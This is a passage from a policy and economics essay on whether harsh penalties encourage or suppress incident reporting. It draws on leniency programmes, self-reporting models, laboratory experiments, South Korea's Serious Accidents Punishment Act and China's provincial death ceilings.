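Supporters of punishment also argue that fairness to people harmed by an incident takes more than fixing the fault. Those people may want a court to establish who was responsible and declare that the conduct was wrong. Immunity can deny them this, and it can leave a company that cut corners better off than a competitor that paid for safety. Hammond admitted that prosecutors had to "swallow hard" when they granted leniency to some companies they would have preferred to prosecute.

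His reply was that cartels may otherwise go "unreported and unpunished". Culprits whom nobody discovers are not held accountable either. Suppose companies are to blame for 100 incidents. Without immunity they report none, and the regulator discovers and punishes 5. With immunity they report 60, and the regulator discovers and punishes 2 of the other 40, the same 5 percent. Punishments fall from 5 to 2, but the number of incidents that come to light rises from 5 to 62. Victims who mainly want to know what happened, or to claim compensation, would probably prefer the system with immunity.

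This reply is weaker if immunity makes companies more careless, or if the regulator would have found the incidents anyway. The second problem is real. According to GAO's figures, about half of successful leniency applications in the six years before the 2004 law concerned cartels that prosecutors already knew about. Those applicants may still have supplied evidence against other cartel members, but they did not reveal a hidden offence.

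A company can also be immune from prosecution and still have to compensate victims. Under the 2004 law, a successful leniency applicant that cooperates with the victims' lawsuit pays for the damage it caused, but not the triple damages that other cartel members face.

### Whether the defence encourages disclosure

A company without records cannot easily prove that it took reasonable precautions. The Home Office says that it will rarely be reasonable to have done no risk assessment, and that an outdated one may cause the defence to fail. A company that decides not to act on a risk should record the decision and the name and position of the person who authorised it.

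These requirements partly address the worry that companies will choose not to look for problems, which van der Merwe and colleagues also raise about negligence claims against AI companies. Slabe's proposal puts the burden of proof on the company, so missing records would hurt its case.

A company can keep good records without sending them to a regulator, though. A report of serious harm could give prosecutors most of what they need to prove the two elements, and the company would then have to defend itself in public. A company with strong records might accept that risk, but one that doubts its precautions has good reason to stay silent. The regulator most needs to hear from companies of the second kind.

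Near misses would usually fall below the harm threshold, so reporting one would not lead to a prosecution for this offence. But the report would show that the company knew about a danger. After a later disaster, that would help the company's defence if it had fixed the problem and help the prosecution if it had not. The defence therefore encourages openness mainly in companies that act on warnings.

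British prosecutors offer a separate reward for reporting. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) says in its guidance that it will invite a company that reports promptly and cooperates fully to negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement, unless there are exceptional circumstances. Knowingly failing to report within a reasonable time counts in favour of prosecution. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) wrote that self-reporting was dwindling when the SFO issued this guidance, although Britain already had its bribery and tax-evasion offences. Those offences evidently did not keep reports coming, though the decline may have had other causes.

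The reward for reporting is also uncertain. Solicitors Journal's *Corporate cooperation with the SFO* notes that the guidance does not guarantee an agreement, and that past agreements seem to have rewarded later cooperation more than the initial report. The SFO may also negotiate with a company that never reported but gave exemplary cooperation once investigators arrived. Some companies may therefore wait to see whether investigators arrive.

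According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen, who worries about companies that avoid monitoring, opposes a compliance defence but supports deferred prosecution agreements. Under such an agreement, prosecutors can reward a company for what it does after an incident, including reporting it, whereas Slabe's defence depends only on the precautions the company took beforehand.

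### What the position predicts

Both sides expect more reports when detection improves, so a rise in reporting after extra inspections would not settle much. They disagree about these cases:

| Change | If punishment produces reports | If punishment suppresses reports |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors convict a prominent company for hiding an incident | Other companies report more | Other companies report less and record less |
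| Fines rise where detection is already likely | Reports hold steady or rise as a share of incidents | The share reported falls |
| A regulator offers immunity to companies that had little to fear | Few companies come forward | Reports rise |
| A country adopts a failure-to-prevent offence | Companies monitor more and report more | Companies add visible safeguards but look for fewer incidents |

The number of reports alone cannot settle any of these cases. If reports fall after a harsh law takes effect, supporters of punishment need to show that harms companies can hardly hide, such as deaths, also fell. That is one reason South Korea's law punishing executives over fatal accidents is a useful test.

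## How penalties can be set so that reporting beats hiding

A heavy fine can encourage or discourage reporting, depending on what a company pays if it reports an incident and what it can expect to pay if it hides one. Lawmakers control much of both amounts. Economists have worked out how the two must compare for reporting to cost less, and some have tested the rules in experiments with students playing for real money.

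### The reporting condition

Let r be the penalty a company pays when it reports an incident. Let F be the fine it pays if it hides the incident and the regulator finds out, and p the detection probability. A risk-neutral company, which cares only about the average cost, reports when

r ≤ p × F

In the earlier example of a $10 million fine and a detection probability of 0.2, the company reports if doing so costs no more than $2 million. The regulator therefore has to offer a discount of at least $8 million, or F × (1 − p), for reporting. The discount has to be larger when detection is less likely. If the detection probability were 0.05, the regulator would have to give up 95 percent of the fine.

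*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that a lower penalty for reported incidents need not weaken deterrence. A company decides how much to spend on prevention by comparing the cost with the penalty it expects after an incident. If r equals pF, it expects to pay $2 million whether it reports the incident or hides it, so it has the same reason to prevent the incident as it would without the reduction.

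The regulator saves money because it does not have to inspect companies that have already reported incidents. Suppose it oversees 1,000 plants, 100 of which have had an incident. It inspects a random 20 percent of the plants that have not reported. Each inspection costs $50,000 and always detects an incident if there has been one.

| | No reporting option | Companies can report for $2 million |
|---|---|---|
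| Incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Incidents the regulator learns of | 20 | 100 |
| Inspections | 200 | 180 |
| Cost of inspections | $10 million | $9 million |
| Total penalties paid | $200 million | $200 million |

The saving is small here because most plants have had no incident and still need inspecting. It would be larger where incidents are common. For safety, the more important change is that the regulator learns of 80 more incidents. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, added that companies that report an incident always clean up the damage, while those that hide it clean up only if caught. In the example, reporting raises the number of clean-ups from 20 to 100.

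The economist Arun Malik independently reached a similar result in 1993, in a model where reporting is compulsory. He also thought that reported violations would probably be cheaper to punish. Murphy and Stranlund (2005) explain in *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations* that this is because a company that has admitted a violation leaves the government with less to prove and is less likely to fight the penalty. Kaplow and Shavell note that reporting also adds a cost, because the regulator has to process every report and collect every payment, which means 100 payments in the example instead of 20. If the 80 extra payments cost more than $12,500 each to handle, the $1 million saved on inspections disappears.

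The result also assumes that the regulator keeps inspecting as often as before. *Self-reporting and Market Structure* (Rablen and Samuel, 2021) models a regulator that resets its inspections once companies can report. Compliance could end up higher or lower than without reporting, depending on how competitive the industry was and whether large firms cost more to inspect. A regulator that receives many reports may be tempted to cut its inspectors, which would lower p and weaken the reason to report. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) compares inspectors to a peacetime army, which has to stay ready even if nobody attacks.

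### Penalties without a discount

Many laws instead punish hiding separately. Hit-and-run laws generally make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident. Under US law, failing to report a release of hazardous substances can lead to a fine for the company or prison for its managers, apart from any penalty for the release.

Suppose a company that reports pays the full fine F, with no discount, and a company caught hiding pays F plus a concealment penalty S. Reporting is then the cheaper choice when F ≤ p × (F + S), which rearranges to

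S ≥ F × (1 − p) / p

With a $10 million fine and a detection probability of 0.2, S must be at least $40 million. A company that hides the incident then has a one in five chance of paying $50 million, the fine plus S. Its expected penalty is $10 million, the same as the cost of reporting.

Now suppose a legislature doubles the fine for the incident to $20 million to be tougher on dangerous companies, but leaves the concealment penalty at $40 million. Reporting now costs $20 million. Hiding costs an expected 0.2 × $60 million, or $12 million, so the company hides.

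| Fine for the incident | Concealment penalty | Detection probability | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | none | 0.2 | $10 million | $2 million | Hide |
| $10 million | $40 million | 0.2 | $10 million | $10 million | Equal |
| $20 million | $40 million | 0.2 | $20 million | $12 million | Hide |
| $20 million | $80 million | 0.2 | $20 million | $20 million | Equal |
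| $20 million | $40 million | 1/3 | $20 million | $20 million | Equal |
| $20 million, cut to $12 million for reporting | $40 million | 0.2 | $12 million | $12 million | Equal |

When reporting and hiding would cost a company the same, economists usually assume that it reports. In practice, a lawmaker would want reporting to cost slightly less.

The last three rows show three ways to undo the damage from the doubled fine. Lawmakers can double the concealment penalty too, raise the detection probability, or give a discount. Both designs, the discount and the concealment penalty, come from one general condition:

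r ≤ p × (F + S)

Whether a company reports depends on how large the penalty for reporting is relative to the penalty for hiding, and on how likely detection is. If lawmakers multiply every penalty by ten, that ratio stays the same and so does the company's choice. Raising fines is therefore safest where the discount for reporting is a percentage of the fine or the concealment penalty is a multiple of it, because the gap then grows with the fine. A concealment penalty fixed in dollars can become too small when the fine goes up.

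The French chemical plant described earlier also faced a penalty for concealment. But at a detection probability of 0.2, a €1,500 fine for not reporting leads a company to report only if reporting costs it €375 or less, and a production halt would cost far more.

A concealment penalty with no discount gives a company more reason to prevent incidents than an 80 percent discount does, because the company expects to pay $10 million per incident instead of $2 million. A legislature that thinks companies are too careless might therefore prefer the concealment penalty, but a $50 million total penalty is harder to impose.

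### When companies cannot pay, or do not expect to be caught

A company with $30 million cannot pay a $50 million penalty. With a 20 percent chance of detection, its expected penalty for hiding an incident is at most $6 million, so it will not report if reporting costs $10 million. The regulator would have to offer a discount that brings this cost down to $6 million, or to $1.5 million if the chance of detection were 5 percent. When a company's ability to pay limits the penalty, the regulator therefore has to offer a discount for reporting, and a larger one for incidents that are harder to detect.

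The threat of prison raises the maximum penalty that individuals can face for hiding. Kaplow and Shavell found that this threat could be very useful, because in their model everyone who is guilty reports and nobody serves the sentence. This depends on inspectors making no mistakes. If they sometimes blame people who did nothing, everyone punished for failing to report is innocent, because the guilty have already confessed.

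Prison terms have a maximum too, so a harsh sentence for the incident itself can leave little room for extra punishment for hiding it. Suppose a court can impose at most ten years and the detection probability is 0.2. Someone who weighs every year equally expects two years from hiding, so they must face no more than two if they report. If the law threatens ten years for the incident, with no reduction for reporting, the court cannot add any punishment for hiding.

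The formulas also treat the detection probability as a single number that everyone knows. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that some people fail to report because they underestimate it, and others because they know it is low in their own case. If the fine is $10 million and the penalty for reporting is $2 million, a company with a 40 percent chance of detection will report, because it expects to pay $4 million if it hides. A company with a 5 percent chance expects to pay $0.5 million and keeps quiet. The regulator then hears mostly from the companies it was most likely to catch.

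### Costs the regulator cannot waive

A report can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and bad press even if the regulator waives the whole fine. Call these costs L. A company that hides the incident also pays them if somebody finds out, so the condition becomes

r + L ≤ p × (F + S + L)

Suppose again that the fine is $10 million, with a detection probability of 0.2 and no concealment penalty. If L is $2.5 million, hiding costs an expected 0.2 × $12.5 million, or $2.5 million, so the regulator would have to waive the entire fine to make reporting cost the same. If L is $5 million, hiding costs an expected $3 million and reporting costs at least $5 million. Even after waiving the fine, the regulator would have to pay the company $2 million to report, and Kaplow and Shavell note that such a payment is contrary to actual practice.

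Adding a concealment penalty can make hiding cost as much as reporting when a discount alone cannot. If the regulator waives the whole fine for companies that report and adds a $10 million penalty for those that hide, the expected cost of hiding rises to 0.2 × $25 million, or $5 million, which equals the cost of reporting. Regulators may therefore need both a waiver and a concealment penalty for companies that fear lawsuits more than they fear regulators.

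These costs are often hard to predict. Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, noted that many people doubted whether US environmental regulators could get more companies to comply by waiving penalties, partly because it was unclear whether a company's own audit could be used against it in court. A cautious lawyer may assume a high L even if no one ends up suing.

### The engineer who knows and the company that pays

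The analysis so far has treated the company as a single decision-maker, but a company usually learns of an incident from an employee, who has separate reasons for speaking or keeping quiet. Suppose the company dismisses anyone who causes a serious incident, and an engineer thinks there is a one in ten chance that somebody will trace a fault to her. She will certainly lose her job if she owns up, but has a 90 percent chance of keeping it if she stays silent. Her choice would be the same even if the regulator waived the company's entire fine.

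The employer also has to meet the reporting condition, by treating staff who come forward better than staff it catches. Kaplow and Shavell mention employers who do this for employees who admit to drug use or stealing. A concealment penalty on the company could push it to treat staff this way, but it might also dismiss people faster to show the regulator that it takes incidents seriously.

As with cartels, an incident that several people know about is harder to hide. Landeo and Spier (2018), in *Ordered Leniency*, tested this at Harvard with 288 participants, mostly students, in anonymous pairs. Both members of a pair had to agree before they could commit a profitable but punishable act. Each then had 90 seconds to decide whether to report it. The fine was 900 tokens. If both stayed silent, the chance of detection was 40 percent, but if one reported, the other's chance of detection rose to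 90 percent. The participants played under one of three rules:

- Under no leniency, a participant who reported paid the full 900.
- Under mild leniency, the first to report paid 420.
- Under strong leniency, the first to report paid 300.

Mild leniency fails the simple reporting condition, because two partners who both kept quiet would each expect to pay only 360. Most participants still reported, and did so quickly. If their partner reported first, staying silent would cost them an expected 810. Reporting and detection rose under both kinds of leniency, and average fines were highest under mild leniency. A regulator may therefore be able to offer a smaller discount when several people know about the incident and do not trust one another.

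The participants were strangers who met once, while engineers on the same team have careers and friendships to protect, so they would probably hold out longer before reporting. The leniency rules also deterred fewer pairs from committing the act than the theory predicted. Some participants underestimated how likely and how heavy the punishment would be, perhaps because each expected to report first.

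### Incidents that nobody looked for

A company cannot report an incident it does not know about. In the 1990s the brewer Coors reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol into the air. It told the state, which sought more than $1 million in fines. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the state would never have known about the violations without the review.

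The reporting condition does not cover this problem. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a plant has an incident its managers have not noticed. The fine is $10 million and the detection probability is 0.2, as before. The table shows the expected penalties, excluding the cost of looking and any benefit from fixing the problem.

| Rule | Expected penalty if the company does not look | Expected penalty if it looks and reports what it finds |
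|---|---|---|
| Report for $2 million | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Report for free | $200,000 | $0 |
| Report for $10 million, with a $40 million concealment penalty | $200,000 | $1 million |

The $2 million penalty for reporting is exactly right for a company that already knows about an incident, but it gives a company no reason to spend money looking for incidents. A full waiver would make it worth spending up to $200,000 on the search. The concealment penalty makes things worse, because a company cannot conceal an incident it never knew about. By staying ignorant, it avoids both the $10 million penalty for reporting and the risk of a $50 million penalty for hiding. A harsh concealment penalty may therefore lead companies to report incidents they already know about while discouraging them from looking for others.

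When a company investigates itself, it can also raise the chance that its violations are detected, as Arlen argued, because the investigation leaves documents that the regulator may find. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose lowering the fine for companies that have investigated and raising it for those that have not, so that both expect to pay the cost of the harm they caused. The regulator usually cannot see whether a company investigated, but how it discovers the violation provides a clue.

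In their example, a company that investigates has a 30 percent chance of detection, and 70 percent of the companies caught after investigating are caught through a revealing document. A company that does not investigate has a 15 percent chance, and documents play a part in only 20 percent of those cases. Suppose the regulator charges eight times the harm when it finds a violation without documents and one and a third times the harm when it finds one with them. (Pfaff and Sanchirico print one-third for the second figure, but solving their equations gives one and a third.)

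- Investigated: 0.21 × 1⅓ + 0.09 × 8 = 1 times the harm
- Did not investigate: 0.03 × 1⅓ + 0.12 × 8 = 1 times the harm

The company then loses nothing by keeping records. This goes against legal instinct, since prosecutors tend to treat an internal document about a danger as proof that the company knew and did nothing. The regulator would also have to estimate, from many cases, how much a company's own investigation changes the chance of detection.

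They also propose an extra fine for harm that the company would have fixed if it had known about it. They call this inverse negligence because it punishes ignorance, whereas criminal law usually punishes knowledge.

They also considered reducing penalties for companies that disclose violations, but saw that a company might report its minor violations to appear cooperative and so keep inspectors away from its serious ones. A regulator that judges the policy by the number of reports could easily mistake this for success.

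### What happened in the laboratory

Regulators rarely know how many incidents companies hide, which makes these rules hard to test. In a laboratory experiment, researchers can set the probability of detection and count every accident.

Murphy and Stranlund recruited 180 students at the University of Massachusetts to each run a simulated business. Students chose the chance of an accident, between 5 and 95 percent, and earned less for choosing a lower chance. There was a 60 percent chance of an audit, and an audit that found an accident brought a $2.50 fine, so hiding an accident cost $1.50 on average. In most rounds, students could instead commit in advance to disclosing any accident for a lower fine. In some of those rounds, they had to pay $0.20 to find out whether an accident had happened.

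Every student played under every rule. The last column subtracts the expected number of fines from the expected number of accidents.

| Cost of finding out | Fine for disclosing | Students who chose to disclose | Expected accidents | Expected audits | Accidents nobody learns of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No disclosure option | – | 91.7 | 108.0 | 37 |
| Free | $2.35 | 38 | 82.9 | 95.8 | 25 |
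| Free | $1.50 | 79 | 91.2 | 82.1 | 19 |
| Free | $0.97 | 117 | 111.6 | 61.3 | 13 |
| $0.20 | $1.50 | 66 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 19 |
| $0.20 | $0.97 | 94 | 98.5 | 72.5 | 16 |
| $0.20 | $0.60 | 134 | 118.7 | 51.0 | 9 |

The results largely support Kaplow and Shavell. When the fine for disclosing was $1.50, equal to the expected cost of hiding, the number of accidents was almost the same as with no disclosure option, and the number that nobody learned of fell by about half. Cutting the fine further led to more disclosures but also more accidents, because students who planned to disclose took less care. At $0.97, there were about 20 more accidents than with no disclosure option, but about 23 fewer that nobody learned of. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each accident does and how much people can learn from a disclosure.

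Students were less willing to disclose when they had to pay to find out. At a fine of $0.97, 117 of them disclosed when finding out was free and 94 when it cost $0.20. Regulators who want companies to search for problems probably have to offer larger discounts, which the experiment suggests lead to more accidents.

Not all the students chose the cheaper option. At $2.35, 38 disclosed even though hiding was clearly cheaper on average, and 63 did not disclose at $0.97, when disclosing was clearly cheaper. Attitudes to risk may explain some of this, but the researchers did not measure them.

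Friesen and Gangadharan (2012), in *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, tested a rule under which reporting an accident cost more on average than hiding it. Their 115 participants at the University of Queensland played 30 rounds of a similar game, with amounts in dollars, and could report accidents in the last 20. Reporting an accident cost $12, while hiding it carried a 50 percent chance of a $15 fine, or $7.50 on average. Participants reported only 15 percent of accidents. Of the participants, 47 percent never reported an accident and 4 percent always did.

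The researchers also varied whether reporting was compulsory. Some participants could report an accident or do nothing. Others had to file a report in every round, so to hide an accident they had to state that none had happened. The penalties were identical, but participants reported 20 percent of accidents under the compulsory rule and 10 percent under the voluntary one. The difference was only marginally significant in a simple comparison, although a regression that controlled for other differences also found a gap of about ten percentage points.

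Before the game, participants had paid themselves from an envelope of coins for solving puzzles, and a third took more than they had earned. The compulsory rule made the most difference to this third, who reported 18 percent of accidents under it and 5 percent under the voluntary rule. Apparently, some people who would cheat unobserved were still reluctant to lie in writing.

This suggests that regulators could easily improve mandatory schemes by putting direct questions on the form, such as whether the vehicle moved after the collision. The person filling it in would then have to either tell the truth or write something false. Cruise's lawyers did not face that choice when they left the dragging out of their written account. But even under the compulsory rule participants hid four accidents in five, so a better form cannot make up for penalties that leave people much better off hiding an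 accident than reporting it.

In both experiments, students played for small sums and knew the exact probability of detection. A company has to guess that probability, and the person guessing may have a career at stake.

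## Do falling incident counts mean fewer incidents or fewer reports?

When recorded incidents fall after a harsh law, supporters of punishment credit the law and critics suspect that people have stopped reporting. The count alone fits either explanation. Murphy and Stranlund could calculate how many accidents to expect in their laboratory, but nobody can do that for a building site or a coal mine, so researchers there have to look for signs in the records that incidents were hidden.

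### How to look for hidden incidents

Deaths are harder to hide than injuries, because a death leaves a body, a family and usually a doctor's certificate, while an employer can persuade a worker with a broken finger to keep quiet. A drop in recorded injuries per death can therefore be a sign of underreporting. Suppose a country records 10 deaths and 1,000 injuries a year before it passes a harsh law. If the law makes all work safer, the country might then record 8 deaths and 800 injuries, which is still 100 injuries per death. If people respond by hiding injuries, it might record 10 deaths and 500 injuries, or 50 per death. The comparison can mislead when a safety measure prevents one kind of accident better than another. Harnesses for roofers, for example, prevent fatal falls but not cut fingers.

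Another sign of misreporting is a cluster of reports just below a penalty threshold, which economists call bunching. If a penalty starts at the tenth death, and the records contain many accidents with nine deaths and hardly any with ten, somebody has probably adjusted the numbers. Bunching can reveal undercounted deaths in recorded accidents, but not accidents that were never recorded.

Researchers can also compare reports with a record that somebody else keeps, as HHS OIG did in its review of hospital care, or with surveys of workers. *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups* (Yang, Krul and Sims, 2022) cites a review of earlier studies in which employees had not reported between 29 and 81 percent of their work injuries and illnesses. Such a gap does not by itself show that punishment discourages reporting. Researchers also need to know whether the gap widened when penalties rose, or is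 wider where penalties are heavier.

### South Korea's threat to executives

In April 2020 a fire in a half-built cold-storage warehouse in South Korea killed 38 workers, twelve years after a similar fire killed 40. Kang (2022), in *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea*, writes that the warehouse owner and the builder received little or no penalty because the victims worked for contractors. Public anger pushed parliament to pass the *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021). The law took effect in January 2022 for businesses with at least 50 employees and construction projects worth at least 5 billion won (about $3.4 million). It has covered smaller businesses since January 2024, but those with fewer than five employees remain exempt.

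An accident falls under the Act if it does any of the following:

- kills at least one person;
- injures at least two people badly enough to need six months of treatment;
- gives at least three people an occupational disease from the same hazard within a year.

The person who runs the business, or an equivalent head of safety, commits an offence if they fail to set up, staff and fund a system for preventing accidents and a serious accident results. When someone dies, the Act lets the court impose at least one year in prison, a fine of up to 1 billion won, or both. Prison is therefore not automatic, contrary to Kang's description. The company faces a separate fine of up to 5 billion won unless it took due care. Victims can also claim up to five times their losses if the violation was intentional or grossly negligent.

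This is close to the failure-to-prevent offence Slabe proposes for AI companies, since the executive's guilt depends on the precautions taken beforehand. The Act neither reduces penalties for those who report nor punishes concealment. It also doesn't cover a single injury, however severe. An employer whose worker loses a hand therefore has no direct reason under the Act to hide it, though the injury might attract inspectors or later help prove that the executive ignored a danger.

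Korean courts have rarely sent anyone to prison. Korea Pro's *South Korea's industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026) covers 39 executives and managers whose convictions over serious accidents became final in the first half of 2026. One went straight to prison and 36 received suspended sentences. An executive following these cases would expect a criminal record but probably not prison, so Korea tests the effect of a severe legal threat that is milder in practice.

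### What the Act did in its first two years

The Act reached large businesses two years before small ones, so researchers can compare the two groups. Park, Woo and Lee did so in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine* in 2026, using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose recorded injuries per 1,000 workers rose from 5 to 5.5 at businesses under the Act and from 8 to 9 at the others. The rate rose by 0.5 less at the covered businesses. Researchers using this method would attribute that difference to the Act, assuming that both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

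An analysis of national statistics for 2017 to 2023 found no statistically significant nationwide fall in injuries or deaths after enforcement began. Recorded occupational disease did fall significantly in construction.

These results give little support to either side. If the threat of prison had quickly made companies much safer, deaths should have fallen at the covered businesses. If it had led them to hide many more injuries, recorded injuries should have fallen there while deaths held steady. Any drop in either deaths or recorded injuries was too small for the study to detect.

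The comparison has weaknesses that could have masked an effect. Small businesses knew from 2021 that the Act would apply to them in 2024, and some may have prepared early. Executives of large companies are also responsible for contractors' workers on sites their company controls, so the Act already covered some deaths among small firms' employees. Companies might also have prevented some injuries and recorded more of the rest, which would leave the recorded rate unchanged.

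Park and colleagues read the fall in construction disease as an early improvement in prevention, but it could also reflect fewer claims. It is hard to establish when a work-related disease began, so employers can dispute a disease claim more easily than a claim for a fall from scaffolding, and the third case from the same hazard brings the Act into play. The recorded rate would fall under either explanation.

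### Korean deaths through 2026

The labour ministry publishes the number of workers killed in accidents that it investigates. Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026) gives the totals for the first nine months of each year. The Korea Times' *Why do workplace fatalities in Korea keep rising despite gov't crackdown* (2025) gives the split by size for 2024 and 2025.

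| January to September | All investigated deaths | Fewer than 50 employees, or small construction sites | Larger workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 510 | – | – |
| 2023 | 459 | – | – |
| 2024 | 443 | 249 | 194 |
| 2025 | 457 | 275 | 182 |
| 2026 | 366 | 223 | 143 |

Deaths fell by 10 percent between 2022 and 2023, hardly changed for two years, and then fell by 20 percent in 2026. The ministry's series began in the year the Act took effect, so it has no earlier figures for comparison. Kang's figures, which come from compensation insurance, show that the rate of fatal accidents was already falling by about 6 percent a year before the Act, from 7.86 per 100,000 workers in 2011 to 4.31 in 2021.

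The fall in deaths in 2026 does not closely match the Act's coverage. In the first half of the year, deaths fell by 24 percent at workplaces with fewer than five employees and the smallest construction sites, but by only 4 percent at workplaces with 50 or more, according to Asia Business Daily's *253 Workers Died in Industrial Accidents in the First Half* (2026). The Act exempts most of the smallest group and has covered the largest since 2022. Larger workplaces caught up over the summer, and by September their deaths were 21 percent lower than a year before. Ministry officials credited inspections, help from local governments and the president's public campaign against workplace deaths. If they are right, the gains came from a greater chance of inspection, with no change in the maximum sentence. But the officials were assessing their own work, and one good year could partly be luck.

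Concealment is unlikely to explain most of the decline. Deaths from falls dropped by 38 percent in the first nine months of 2026, and a builder's death in a fall from a roof is hard to hide. Deaths in manufacturing rose, largely because a single factory fire killed 14 people.

Officials can still leave a death out of a count even if nobody hides it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Uptick in workplace fatalities wrongfoots Lee's 'war on industrial accidents'* (2025) defines the investigated deaths as those caused by an employer's failure to meet its legal safety duties, so someone has to judge whether each death qualifies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre carried a report that official statistics left out some deaths at power plants because the workers had non-standard contracts.

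The insurance count is broader and includes accidents that were nobody's fault. In 2025 the insurer approved death benefits in 872 fatal accidents, 45 more than in 2024, and the ministry investigated 605 deaths, 16 more than in 2024. Officials attribute most of the rise in the insurance count to people who work without a standard employment contract, according to the Financial News's *Deaths from occupational accidents rose by 16 to 605 last year* (2026). Excluding them, the insurance count rose only from 726 to 735. The two counts therefore moved in the same direction through 2025. The insurance figures for 2026 will show whether the sharp fall in investigated deaths also appears in a count that does not depend on finding fault.

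### Korea's missing injuries

Korea's injury and death rates seemed inconsistent long before the Act. Min, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Mining Hidden Knowledge About Illegal Compensation for Occupational Injury*, report that 0.53 percent of Korean workers had a recorded non-fatal injury in 2014, compared with an average of 2.7 percent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Yet Korea's rate of work-related deaths was the highest in the group.

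Kang gives 5.81 accident deaths per 100,000 workers for the same year. With 530 recorded injuries per 100,000, that is about 90 injuries per death. The Korea Times reports a recent OECD average of about 2.6 deaths per 100,000, which would mean roughly 1,000 injuries per death in a typical member country. These figures mix years and national definitions, and a larger share of injuries in Korean construction may be fatal. But a tenfold gap is hard to explain unless Korean employers left a great many injuries unreported.

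They did this through a practice called *gong-sang*. By law, accident insurance covers a worker who needs more than three days of treatment. Under *gong-sang*, the employer pays the medical bills and lost wages directly, and the worker agrees not to claim. According to Min and colleagues, employers do this to avoid penalties under the older safety law, higher insurance premiums and, for builders, restrictions on government contracts. Often the worker has little choice. The researchers collected 2,210 posts about *gong-sang*, written between 2006 and 2017, from websites where people ask labour lawyers questions. About 60 percent concerned the choice between taking the employer's money and claiming on the insurance. Subcontractors' employees, day labourers and hand injuries came up often. The posts can't be used to estimate how many injuries employers hid, since only people who were worried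 and online wrote them.

Employers were therefore hiding injuries well before executives faced the new offence, mostly for financial reasons. Critics of harsh punishment can argue that a modest cost for each report was enough to suppress reporting, while supporters can argue that employers hid injuries because they rarely got caught. Under the reporting condition, both arguments can be right.

The recorded figures have since become more plausible. Park Jong-sik (2025), in *산재예방 중장기 전략과 패러다임 전환*, an article on accident prevention for the Korea Labor Institute, puts recorded casualties at between 50,000 and 60,000 in 1998 and about 137,000 in 2023. Accident deaths fell from 1,662 to 812 over the same period, so recorded casualties per accident death rose from a little over 30 to about 170. He attributes the rise partly to less concealment and partly to wider insurance. Insurance coverage reached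 workplaces of every size in 2000 and workers in looser work arrangements from 2008, and the news outlet BizHankook links a steep rise in claims after 2018 to a further expansion of coverage. More people also now claim for diseases.

At the ten largest builders, which the Act has covered from the start, recorded casualties rose 11 percent to 2,571 in 2024, according to figures that BizHankook obtained through a member of parliament. Deaths at these companies rose from 10 to 21. If the threat of prison had led big builders to hide injuries on a large scale, their recorded casualties should have fallen. They could still have hidden somewhat more injuries than before if accidents increased by a larger amount.

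Nobody seems to have published a count of the injuries that Korean employers have hidden since 2022, though the data for one probably exist. Min and colleagues point out that treatment for a hidden work injury often ends up as a claim on the national health insurance, so researchers could search those claims for crushed hands and broken legs among construction workers that never appear in the accident insurance records. For now, there is reasonable evidence from Korea that the Act did not cause reporting to collapse, but little evidence about subtler effects.

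How companies responded internally is also unclear. Edaily's *CEO 처벌 커지자 달라진 기업…안전 예산, R&D보다 빨리 늘었다* (2026) reported that companies' safety budgets had grown faster than their research budgets as executives' liability increased. Labour lawyers and safety officers quoted in The Korea Times feared "paper compliance", in which a company produces documents for its defence without making work safer. The larger budgets could have paid for safer work or for this kind of paperwork.

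### China's death ceilings

Deaths may be harder to hide than injuries, but officials could still adjust death counts under a Chinese programme. In 2004 China's central government gave each province an annual "death ceiling", a maximum number of accidental deaths overall and in categories such as coal mining, fire and road traffic. Officials whose provinces exceeded the ceiling risked their promotions. The safety regulator published the figures in the *People's Daily*, so anybody could see which provinces had failed.

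Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, collected figures for 2005 to 2012 and divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling, so a result above one meant that the province had missed its target. If officials could not influence the figures precisely, about as many provinces should have landed just above one as just below it. Fisman and Wang used a standard test to estimate how densely the results cluster on each side of the ceiling. For total deaths, the estimate was 2.72 lower just above it than just below it. The test normally expresses this gap in logarithms, which would make results just over the ceiling about one-fifteenth as common as results just under it. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

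The break appeared only at the end of the year. When Fisman and Wang repeated the analysis with deaths up to September, the results were smoothly distributed in almost every category except coal. The break was smallest for fires and for accidents that killed at least three people, which are harder to relabel.

Relabelling was apparently easy in other cases. Road deaths counted towards the ceiling only if the victim died within seven days, so a death on the eighth day was recorded as natural. In the American Economic Association interview *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), Fisman said the claim was that officials found some margin on which to "fudge the numbers", not that deaths went unreported.

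Reported deaths fell by about 45 percent between 2005 and 2012, but Fisman and Wang could not say how much of the fall was real. Officials nearing their ceiling in November could have shut a dangerous mine for the rest of the year, which would also produce a break in December. Some provinces also tied city officials' promotions to local ceilings. This was associated with a drop of about ten percentage points in the chance of exceeding the provincial ceiling, from an average of 19 percent, although the result was only marginally significant. Among provinces that met their ceilings, results were nearly identical with and without the local rule. That pattern fits officials doing just enough to get under the ceiling, whether by improving safety or by adjusting the numbers.

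The programme is weak evidence about the effects of prison. Its penalty was a stalled career, which is less severe than prison but far more certain, because one extra death on the published list was enough to trigger it. More importantly, the people facing the penalty belonged to the governments that supplied the numbers, and Fisman and Wang found no record of central investigations into manipulation. Korean executives, by contrast, do not compile the ministry's death count. The Chinese result is therefore a warning about penalties of any severity that depend on a count the punished person can alter.

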